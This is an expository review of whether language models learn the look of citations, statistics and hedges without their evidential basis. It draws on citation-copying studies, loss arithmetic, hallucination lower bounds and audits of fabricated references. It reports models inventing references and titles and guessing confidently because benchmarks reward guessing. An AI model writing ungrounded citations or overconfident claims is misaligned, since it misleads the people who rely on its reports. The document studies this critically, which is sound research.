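# Citations, statistics and hedges in language models: does pretraining teach their form without their function?

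## What citations, statistics and hedges do, and how a language model learns to write them

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They learn to do this from very large collections of human writing, which are full of markers of evidence. These are expressions that help a reader judge how much support a claim has, such as a reference to a study, a percentage or a "probably". Chatbots based on language models use these markers fluently, but sometimes the study does not exist, nobody measured the percentage, or the "probably" reflects no particular degree of doubt. One explanation is that training on human text teaches a model what the markers look like and where they go, but not what they depend on. To judge that explanation, we first need to understand what the markers do for people, who do not always use them carefully or honestly themselves.

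### Form, function and a test

Here is an invented example: "A 2019 study by Okafor and Lind found that nurses on night shifts made 12% more dosing errors than nurses on day shifts. Fatigue may explain the difference." The citation gives the reader a source to check and two people to hold responsible. The reader learns from the statistic that somebody counted errors and how large the gap was. The hedge, "may", shows that the writer has data on the errors but only a conjecture about their cause.

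All of this holds only if the words depend on the evidence. If the study had found 3%, a careful writer would have written 3%. If nobody had run the study, the writer would have left out both the citation and the figure. If later experiments had confirmed the role of fatigue, the writer would have written "explains" instead of "may explain". This dependence on evidence is the marker's function. Its form is its appearance and position in the text, such as two surnames and a year, a number with a percent sign, or a modal verb before a causal one. Its grounding is the source, measurement or degree of confidence it ought to reflect. The test for function is whether the marker would change or disappear if the evidence did.

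You can't tell from a single sentence whether a citation, statistic or hedge has its function, that is, whether it depends on evidence the writer has. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes "genuine" markers of uncertainty, which name or imply some evidential basis, from "performed" hesitancy, which has only the tone of doubt. One of its examples of well-proportioned hedging is "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." But a writer with no studies in mind could write the same sentence. The categories are useful for sorting wording, but they don't show whether either kind has a function. Accuracy doesn't settle this either, since a correct figure may be a lucky guess, and a writer who mistypes a figure from a source has still more or less relied on evidence.

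Some markers are also easier to test than others. The codebook of *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, separates broad attribution, such as "research suggests", from material a reader can inspect, such as a link. A reader can search for a made-up reference and find no trace of it, but "research suggests" names no source to search for.

Researchers can change the evidence and see whether the marker changes. Turkish is useful for this because its past-tense verbs take different suffixes. The suffix *-DI* goes with stronger commitment to a statement, and *-mIş* goes with weaker commitment, often to something the speaker has only heard or inferred. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) varied the credibility of the source and found that people chose relatively more *-DI* when the source was trustworthy. One language model,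 Gemma-3-27B-IT, shifted in the same direction under one way of asking, but in most of the models the shift was weak, absent or unstable.

### How human writers use the same markers

Sociologists of science have argued since the 1970s that references also serve to persuade. On this view, authors cite papers that their readers already regard as authoritative, both to lend that authority to their own results and to show which part of the research community they belong to. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references they had made. The respondents reported that 54% of the references had at most a minor influence on the research choices in the citing paper, though a reference can support a claim without having shaped the research. The estimated chance that a reference had a major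 influence rose with the cited paper's citation count, from 6.2% for a paper with one citation to 20.6% for a paper with 10,000.

Hedges also have social uses. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines a hedge as an expression that indicates either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second part of the definition includes writers who are sure of a claim but prefer not to sound certain. Hyland finds that academics hedge to state uncertain things precisely, to protect their reputations in case a claim proves wrong, and to show respect to the colleagues who will accept or reject it. Only the first of these uses counts as function under the test.

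In Hyland's corpus of 56 research articles from eight disciplines, hedges averaged 14.6 per 1,000 words, ranging from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing. They were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same disciplines. These differences partly reflect the evidence, because textbooks mostly present settled claims and research on human subjects leaves more room for doubt. Audience also matters, since textbook authors don't have to persuade experts. A reader could therefore predict much of the hedging from genre and discipline alone.

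Authors often do not read what they cite. In 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* used misprints to estimate how often this happens. Two people who each take a reference from the original will hardly ever make the same mistake. For one wrong digit in a four-digit page number, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of an accidental repeat at one in 10,000. A repeated misprint is therefore a sign that somebody copied the reference from another paper's list. They examined a well-known physics paper with 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared in 78 papers. If each distinct misprint came from somebody who had consulted the original, readers make up 45/196 of citers, or 23%. In a fuller model, each new citer either consults the original or copies from an earlier paper, and may add a new misprint in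 both cases. This model gives 22%, or 17% without the assumption that the share of misprints has stopped changing. They therefore estimated that only about 20% of citers read the original.

"Read" is used loosely here to include anyone who took the details from the paper itself or from a trusted database. The weak point is that an author may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that this saved no effort before the internet, which is plausible but not measured. Their later *Theory of citing* (2011) also discusses an older study by Broadus, of 148 papers, that put the copied share at only 23%. They object that Broadus counted only copying from one particular book. The true share is uncertain, but copying is common.

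A reference can spread even when the work it cites doesn't exist. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated "The art of writing a scientific article", an article that the publisher Elsevier had made up to show authors how to format a bibliography. The citation index Web of Science listed 398 papers citing it. Nearly 90% were conference papers, whose authors most likely typed over a template and left the sample reference in place. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most cited of these papers, and eight of the 12 cited the phantom article in support of a statement on an unrelated subject. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that the count had since reached about 500. The mistake came from carelessness, and fewer than 0.5% of papers in the most affected conference series contained it, but it shows that human authors also produce citations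 that are only form.

Selective citation of real papers does greater harm. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, classified the 675 citations linking them as supportive, neutral or critical, and analysed them as a network. Of the ten key papers with original data, four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Review articles amplified the imbalance, and 95% of all citation chains ran through four reviews from one research group. Some authors stated as fact what their source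 had offered as a hypothesis.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and a study of one claim in one specialty can't establish how common the problem is across science. The study does show how the test can fail across a whole literature, since citations barely changed when contrary evidence appeared. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

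Statistics spread in the same way. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, followed two familiar figures through 3,693 documents: irrigation's 40% share of world crop production and its 70% share of freshwater withdrawals. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths led to documents that had no supporting data or did not contain the number at all. Given the available data, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 50% for cr production and from 45% to 90% for withdrawals. In 9% of the paths, authors dropped qualifiers, so that "approximately 70%" became "70%" and a range of 40–45% became 40%. In about 8%, authors added an uncertainty that their source had not expressed.

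### How a model comes to write them

A language model learns from writing of this kind and from a great deal of more careful writing. In the first stage, pretraining, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text in the manner of similar texts. Given the opening lines of a bibliography, for example, it writes more entries. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

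A trained model can get a reference from parametric memory, which is whatever it can recall from its weights, or from retrieval, in which software fetches documents while the model is answering and adds them to its input. The model has a text on hand for the citation to match only when it uses retrieval, though a reference recalled from memory can still be correct.

The difference matters because of how developers prepare training text. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) point out that the standard practice is to train on text separated from its origin. The citations in scientific articles give sources only for statements borrowed from elsewhere, and the rest of each article has no label showing where it is from. So a model may see a vast number of citations and still have little to connect what it learned with the document it learned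 it from.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular language models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT gave a title from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek gave one from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, but each title had the form of a computer science dissertation title.

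### Three claims

Concluding from such cases that models learn form without function means making three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that language models produce ungrounded markers. A single reference to a nonexistent work proves this for the model that produced it, and only a very large check that found none would count against it. The rate still has to be measured. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. Even if the argument is sound, it addresses only whether false output occurs.

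The claim that a model's markers are insensitive to grounding is much stronger than the claim that some of them are ungrounded. A model that invented 5% of its references and attached a warning to exactly those would produce ungrounded citations, but its warnings would be perfectly sensitive to grounding. A model would show insensitivity if it supplied references as readily, gave figures as exactly and hedged as rarely on a made-up subject as on a well-studied one, or if its wording did not change when an experimenter replaced a strong source with a weak one. Markers that changed in the right direction would be evidence against insensitivity.

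Results between these extremes need careful interpretation, because a marker can correlate with something that merely tends to accompany good evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Such a model would look sensible wherever the popular sources were also reliable.

The last claim is that pretraining causes the insensitivity. The most direct support would be base models that already show it and whose behaviour changes when researchers alter the pretraining text. It would count heavily against the claim if a base model's markers followed the evidence but stopped doing so after post-training. Patterns in the training text are weaker evidence. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty are associated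 with answers on question-and-answer websites and expressions of certainty with questions. They suggest that models may be imitating this usage rather than reporting their own doubts. The association fits the claim but does not show that the models learned their behaviour from this text.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce some hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) even if its training text contained no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, they expect the model to get at least 20% wrong. Many bibliographic details are presumably facts of this kind. This explanation also attributes the errors to pretraining,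 but to information missing from the text, and it predicts that a model will cite famous works correctly and obscure ones badly.

A gap in a model's knowledge does not explain why it writes a precise reference instead of "I don't know." *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If a model has such a signal but its wording does not reflect it, the knowledge gap is only part of the explanation.

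Models may get citations wrong because they have no way to look them up, as a scholar reciting references from memory would get some wrong. If so, retrieval should largely fix the problem. Models that still attach citations to claims the retrieved documents don't support would be evidence against this explanation.

Another possible cause of overconfidence is that models are rewarded for guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore expects *p* points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 −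 *t*) points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes that the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and that post-training passes this preference on to the model. If these rewards are the main cause, overconfident markers should become more common during post-training and rarer when developers change the scoring.

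Finally, a model may invent references because the user asked for them. A request for five references on a subject discourages the reply that there are only two, so a model that supplies five may be following the request more than confusing what counts as evidence. Kalai and colleagues removed this demand in one case, asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

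## How next-word prediction could teach the marker without the evidence

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce a single number, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, the loss is

−ln *q*(*t*₁) − ln *q*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) − … − ln *q*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

where *q*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second token after the first, and so on. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 adds 6.91. The unit is the nat.

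Only text enters this formula. A researcher who writes that errors rose by 12% has usually looked at a spreadsheet first, but looking at a spreadsheet leaves no token behind. The model receives the words before "12%" and then "12%" itself. Other writers may have written much the same words with different data in front of them. Let *c* be the preceding text, *m* a marker and *e* the evidence the writer had. The prediction with the lowest loss is then

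*p*(*m* | *c*) = Σₑ *p*(*e* | *c*) × *p*(*m* | *c*, *e*)

The last term, *p*(*m* | *c*, *e*), describes how writers use the marker given particular evidence. For a careful writer it changes with *e*, and that dependence is the marker's function. Even in human text the dependence is weak, because many writers copy references they have not read. The model learns the left-hand side, which averages over all the evidence that might lie behind such a passage. If the preceding text reveals the evidence, the average includes only that case and the model can learn the dependence. A prediction based on text that reveals nothing about the evidence cannot change with it.

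### A thousand passages on one topic

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages on one topic, each ending in a citation. 600 of them cite the same famous paper, and the other 400 each cite a different paper that appears only once. Suppose the wording of a passage gives no clue to its source. The predictions that best fit these passages give the famous paper a probability of 0.6 and each rare paper 0.001.

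Suppose a passage's true source is one of the rare papers. The best predictor assigns the famous paper 600 times the probability of the right one. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, the model cites the famous paper in all 400 of these passages. If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, the model names the right paper once in 1,000 attempts on average. The model makes these errors even though its training has worked correctly. Its average loss on the choice of paper is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 6.91, or about 3.07 nats per passage, which is the lowest any predictor can reach without more information.

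Before it names a paper, the model also has to predict that a citation comes next. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the loss by ln(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64 nats, each time a citation follows, and by about 642 nats across the 1,000 passages. When no citation follows, the same change raises the loss by 2.30 nats, so if one follows 95% of the time, the average reduction is 0.49 nats. Learning when to expect a citation also improves prediction on every other topic where people cite in the same way.

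Learning which rare paper belongs to which passage would reduce the loss far more, by up to 6.91 nats per passage and about 2,760 nats across all 400. But the model would have to identify a distinguishing detail in each passage and store 400 separate associations, each useful only once. Getting sources right therefore does lower the loss, but the form is much easier to learn, and one would expect a model to learn it sooner and more completely.

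New passages on the topic may also cite papers outside the sample. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, estimates how often this will happen from the share of citations in the sample that are to papers cited exactly once. Here that share is 400 of 1,000, so about 40% of new passages will cite a paper outside the sample. A good predictor therefore has to reserve about 0.4 of its probability for references it has not seen on this topic. If it has not seen them elsewhere either, it can only spread that probability over strings that look like suitable references.

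### How real details make a false reference

A model writes a reference piece by piece. Suppose it has seen two papers on a topic, one by Marsh from 2011 in a nursing journal and one by Devi from 2016 in a sleep journal (both invented here). If it has learned that each surname, year and journal is common in this area, but not which ones go together, it gives each option a probability of 0.5, so all eight combinations are equally likely. Only two match a paper, so three quarters of the references it writes are false, although every detail comes from a paper it has seen.

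Mixing references in this way raises the loss. Three independent choices give a loss of 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 nats, whereas a model that had learned the links would have a loss of 0.693 on the surname and zero on the rest. For papers in the training text, mixed references are therefore a sign of incomplete learning. Small gaps in learning can spoil many references, because each reference has many parts. If a model gets each of five fields right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 59% of its references will be entirely correct.

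In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers are wrong, though they have the right initials, which the models could take from the question. Claude gave the name of a supposed investment fund, which didn't fit the letters. All three models had been through post-training, so the example illustrates the pattern but can't show which stage of training produced it.

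### Lower bounds on error

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the Good–Turing argument into a theorem. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday, that nobody could work out from other facts. MF is the number of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. By the Good–Turing estimate, roughly that share of new text will state facts the model has never seen.

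Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the probabilities it gives to pieces of information match, on average, how often they occur in real text. A calibrated model must therefore put a total probability of about MF on unseen statements. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. For at least 99% of training sets,

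hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. They also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than MF, so nobody can raise the bound much in general.

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that every such fact is true, that the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and that the model writes without a prompt. The simplest version also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, which strengthens the result. Kalai and Vempala concede that some may make it harder. For instance, having several facts in one document might help a real model avoid errors.

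In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They did this by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from the set *E* of all plausible errors. The model takes the test by calling a text valid whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

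error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of two appears directly when the model misclassifies an error as valid. The error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. The model can also misclassify valid texts as errors because it gives them too little probability. Calibration requires it to put about as much total probability on low-rated texts as the training distribution does. Valid texts can receive very little of this probability, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and errors receive the rest.

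A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is about 0.005. A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the items in such a test will therefore get at least 19% of its answers wrong.

The argument depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining tends to make it small. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the probability those texts have in the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by *s*, then rescale so that all the probabilities sum to one, the size of δ equals the size of the loss's slope at *s* = 1. If that slope is not zero, some other value of *s* would lower the loss, so training can still easily improve the model.

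For facts without a pattern, the bound comes down to counting. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, leaving aside any "I don't know". With *N* training examples and a singleton rate *sr*, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

*sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their rule of thumb about birthdays is this formula without the small terms. Those terms are only small for large collections. With a million examples, the one that contains *N* takes 12 percentage points off the bound, and with a billion it takes off half a point.

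The proof holds however many times "I don't know" appears in the training text, so adding admissions of ignorance to an error-free corpus would not be enough to remove these errors from a base model.

### What the bounds leave open

Kalai and Vempala expect references to have a low singleton rate, meaning that few appear only once in the training text. People publish to be noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's website, in a CV and in several indexes. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a model to invent references. Kalai and colleagues repeat the point in 2026 and suggest that invented references come from the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text.

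They illustrate this kind of fault with a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model can use words from much further back, but if it fails to link an author to the right year, more copies of the reference in the training text may not fully correct the problem.

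The argument about publicity is plausible, but it isn't based on a count. It also concerns whether a paper exists, not what the paper supports. A reference may appear on twenty web pages while only one passage connects it to a particular claim, so the pairing of claim and source would be a singleton even though the reference is not. The same reasoning as for birthdays suggests that models would attach real papers to the wrong claims more often than they invent papers, at least for works that appear often, but neither theorem tests this.

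The bounds do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that avoids it by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. This system does not contradict the theorem, because it would predict ordinary text terribly and its δ would be large. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior by making it predict text less accurately.

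*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses a different kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that every model must hallucinate. Its proof lists all models and, for each one, picks a question and defines the correct answer as something other than that model's output. The proof makes no allowance for abstention, so a model that replied "I don't know" would count as hallucinating.

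In 2026 Kalai and colleagues also tested abstention on four models. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers to each question agreed, and abstained if they did not. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. The other three models also made fewer errors and gave fewer correct answers. Disagreement between a model's answers is evidently a useful sign that it lacks the fact, even when each answer sounds certain.

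The singleton bound applies to an algorithm that has only its training examples to go on, so it doesn't cover a model that retrieves an obituary while answering. But Kalai and colleagues point out that search will sometimes find nothing, and that a model may still have an incentive to guess then.

The theorems are about how often a base model writes falsehoods. More important for citations and hedges, they do not show that its output is insensitive to grounding. If anything, they assume the opposite, since a calibrated model's probabilities follow how often things are true in the training text. This assumption is weak (a model that gave every text the same probability would have δ = 0), but it allows for a base model whose probabilities are a good guide to what it doesn't know, even though its sentences express none of that uncertainty.

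### When prediction favours function

The averaging formula also shows when a model should learn what a marker depends on, such as when a source recurs with the same claim. If 50 passages make a claim and cite the same paper, learning the pair might raise the paper's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 and reduce the loss by 6.8 nats each time, or 340 in total. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. The same should hold for a field's classic papers.

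A model that has memorised which paper goes with a well-known claim will pass many checks, and its citation depends on the claim. Tests can show whether the citation also depends on the evidence only when the usual pairing is wrong or no pairing exists.

Next-word prediction also favours function when the evidence is in the text. If a table shows 12 errors in 80 doses and the next sentence begins "The error rate was", a model that can do the division will predict "15%" with near certainty. A model that predicts only that a whole-number percentage comes next, and treats 100 values as equally likely, has a loss of 4.6 nats. The same holds for a citation that has to match an entry in a reference list, or for a cautious conclusion after a paragraph on the small size of the sample. In such passages *c* contains *e*, and the loss falls when the model uses *e*. Research articles contain many of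 these passages, so pretraining includes a lot of practice in basing markers on evidence. It doesn't include this practice where the evidence is outside the text, as it usually is when a chatbot answers a short question from memory.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A model might also learn that some sources deserve more weight than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a Wikipedia article is likely to be more useful for predicting other text than a post on the message board 4chan. They tested whether ordinary training on next-word prediction is enough for a model to learn such differences.

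They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion weights, by continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset. The data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. For most people, they replaced the name with a random alias. In the first stage, they trained the model on questions and answers such as "What did xyz do? Queen" and, as separate documents, definitions linking an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did.

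In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, all of them true whichever tag they carried. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about these aliases, the model answered better if the definition had come with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because the stage included no questions and the training loss was nearly identical for both tags. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of document. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn without any procedure designed for that purpose.

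The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew with size. It also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and T5. A weak version appeared in a very small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect does not require pretraining on human text.

In another test they varied how often the tag was right. A tag that was right half the time made no difference, but one that was right 95% of the time influenced the model more than the facts did, much as a reader might believe a claim because of the journal it appeared in. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more fully than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on answers that showed which definitions were false.

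Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recover which tag had come with an alias's definition. The probe failed with their standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A failed probe is only modest evidence that information is absent, but this one suggests that a model can learn more from reliable sources without being able to tell afterwards which source a fact came from. Such a model would have better beliefs as a result, but no basis for citing a source for them.

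Krasheninnikov and colleagues have only a partial explanation. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction more similar to that of learning the matching answers. It is unclear what produces this alignment. The effect almost vanished when they updated the weights on all the data at once, but the model's general performance fell too. One result also doesn't fit the explanation. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that carried a new tag than with those that carried the reliable one.

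In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested source reliability with something closer to ordinary citations. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet's version. Depending on the condition, these matched TechNews in 100%, 90%, 75% or 50% of cases and BusinessNews in the rest. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did, which it could answer only by choosing between the outlets.

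| Share of cases in which TechNews was right | Share of answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These are averages over five training runs. At 75% reliability, a model that followed each outlet as often as it had been right would have chosen TechNews 75% of the time. GPT-3 chose it 92% of the time, which is closer to the better strategy of always following the more reliable outlet. The 60% in the last row, where the two outlets were equally reliable, may be chance or a slight initial preference for the name TechNews.

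The task only required the model to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave as the more reliable outlet said the chatbot would, but the early results were inconclusive. Their experiment and the one with tags both measured which statements a model repeated or relied on, not whether it wrote citations or hedges that reflected the reliability of a source.

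*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference to an explanation. The model sees facts that agree with one source and conflict with another, and infers the hypothesis that would explain them, which is that the first source is more reliable. This describes well what the model achieves, but it doesn't explain how the weights come to encode it.

These datasets are much simpler than a pretraining corpus. Both experiments put a label right next to each statement, compared only two main sources, and made each source equally reliable on every subject. Pretraining text often doesn't identify its source, and a newspaper may be reliable on elections but not on medicine. Berglund and colleagues think a larger and more varied corpus could make this kind of learning harder, because the model has more to search through, or easier, because it has more knowledge to connect things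 to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say an important next step is to test this on the data that real models train on.

Studies of finished models offer indirect evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave language models conflicting facts from different sources in a single prompt and found that they consistently preferred sources with better reputations, even when they could abstain. The models must have learned those reputations during training, perhaps while learning to predict text, or perhaps later from people who preferred answers that relied on respectable sources.

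## References written from memory

Language models invent many references, though Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no reason to expect this, since few papers appear only once in a model's training text. In an early test, published in 2023, Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 subjects and looked up all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Later audits cover far more models and references, but software does most of the checking, and the rates depend on how the software decides whether a work exists.

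### Checking whether a work exists

The software searches one or more databases for the title of each reference. OpenAlex is an open catalogue of research works, Crossref is a large registry of digital object identifiers (DOIs, permanent codes for papers), and the preprint server arXiv holds papers that may not have appeared in a journal. The software scores how closely the best match resembles the reference and accepts the reference if the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly reject real works that are missing from the databases, especially reports, books and papers in small journals. It can also make mistakes when a model cites a real work under a slightly wrong title, because the result then depends on how strict the threshold is.

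*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A citation passed if the similarity was above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. In published papers, 0.4% of citations failed, compared with 50.3% of the citations that models wrote. The researchers checked 400 of the failed references by hand and disagreed with the software about eight. The method compares only titles, so a reference with a real title and the wrong authors passes.

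Measured fabrication rates can depend heavily on the score a reference needs to count as real. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) scored references out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and the rest on the authors and year. Ten models had fabrication rates between 11.4% and 56.8% with a threshold of 80, which Naser used for the headline rates, and between 9.3% and 23.8% for the same references with a threshold of 65. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of works that don't exist. When another model searched the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were genuine. References in this range make up 58% of all those counted as fabricated in the headline rates, so most of that total are probably real works with some details wrong.

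*Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models supply references for 63,944 passages that called for a citation. About 30% of GPT-5.1's references matched nothing in the database used to check them. In a sample of 100 of these, 21 were real works that the search had missed, 51 were real works under an inaccurate title, and 28 did not exist. That puts GPT-5.1's fabrication rate at around 8%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, 60% of references were unmatched and 73 of the 100 sampled did not exist, so its rate was around 44%. Counting every unmatched reference as fabricated therefore exaggerates the fabrication rate more for GPT-5.1, the more accurate model.

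### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, and got about 332,000 usable references. Half of them failed the title check. The failure rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5, 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.9% for Hunyuan-A13B, a smaller model from Tencent. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

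The researchers switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning for some of these requests, and the average rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. Working search should have lowered it, but the researchers acknowledge that the settings of the third-party service they used to reach the models may not have activated the developers' own search tools. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that do search.

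Naser's audit covered ten mostly mid-sized models and 69,557 references in four fields. At the strict threshold, the share of references counted as invented ranged from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. The share was 74.1% when prompts asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when they asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 42%, so the overall rate must include references from other prompts. In one condition, the prompt listed candidate papers for the model to choose from, and those references would nearly all be real. If the total includes them, they make the headline rates understate how often models invent references from memory, though the strict threshold biases the rates in the other direction.

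Models rarely invent citations when the prompt supplies the papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave 11 models lists of papers to cite from, and on average at most 1.2% of each model's citations matched no listed paper. This fits the earlier point about prediction, because a model can easily learn to base a citation on evidence in its input.

Newer models are not always better at recalling references. In Naser's audit, the error rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Under the looser threshold, the rates moved in the same directions but by less. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared recent open models with their predecessors, all without internet access. The newer models cited far more references, and the number of false references per answer rose in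 all four pairs, even where the percentage of references that were false did not.

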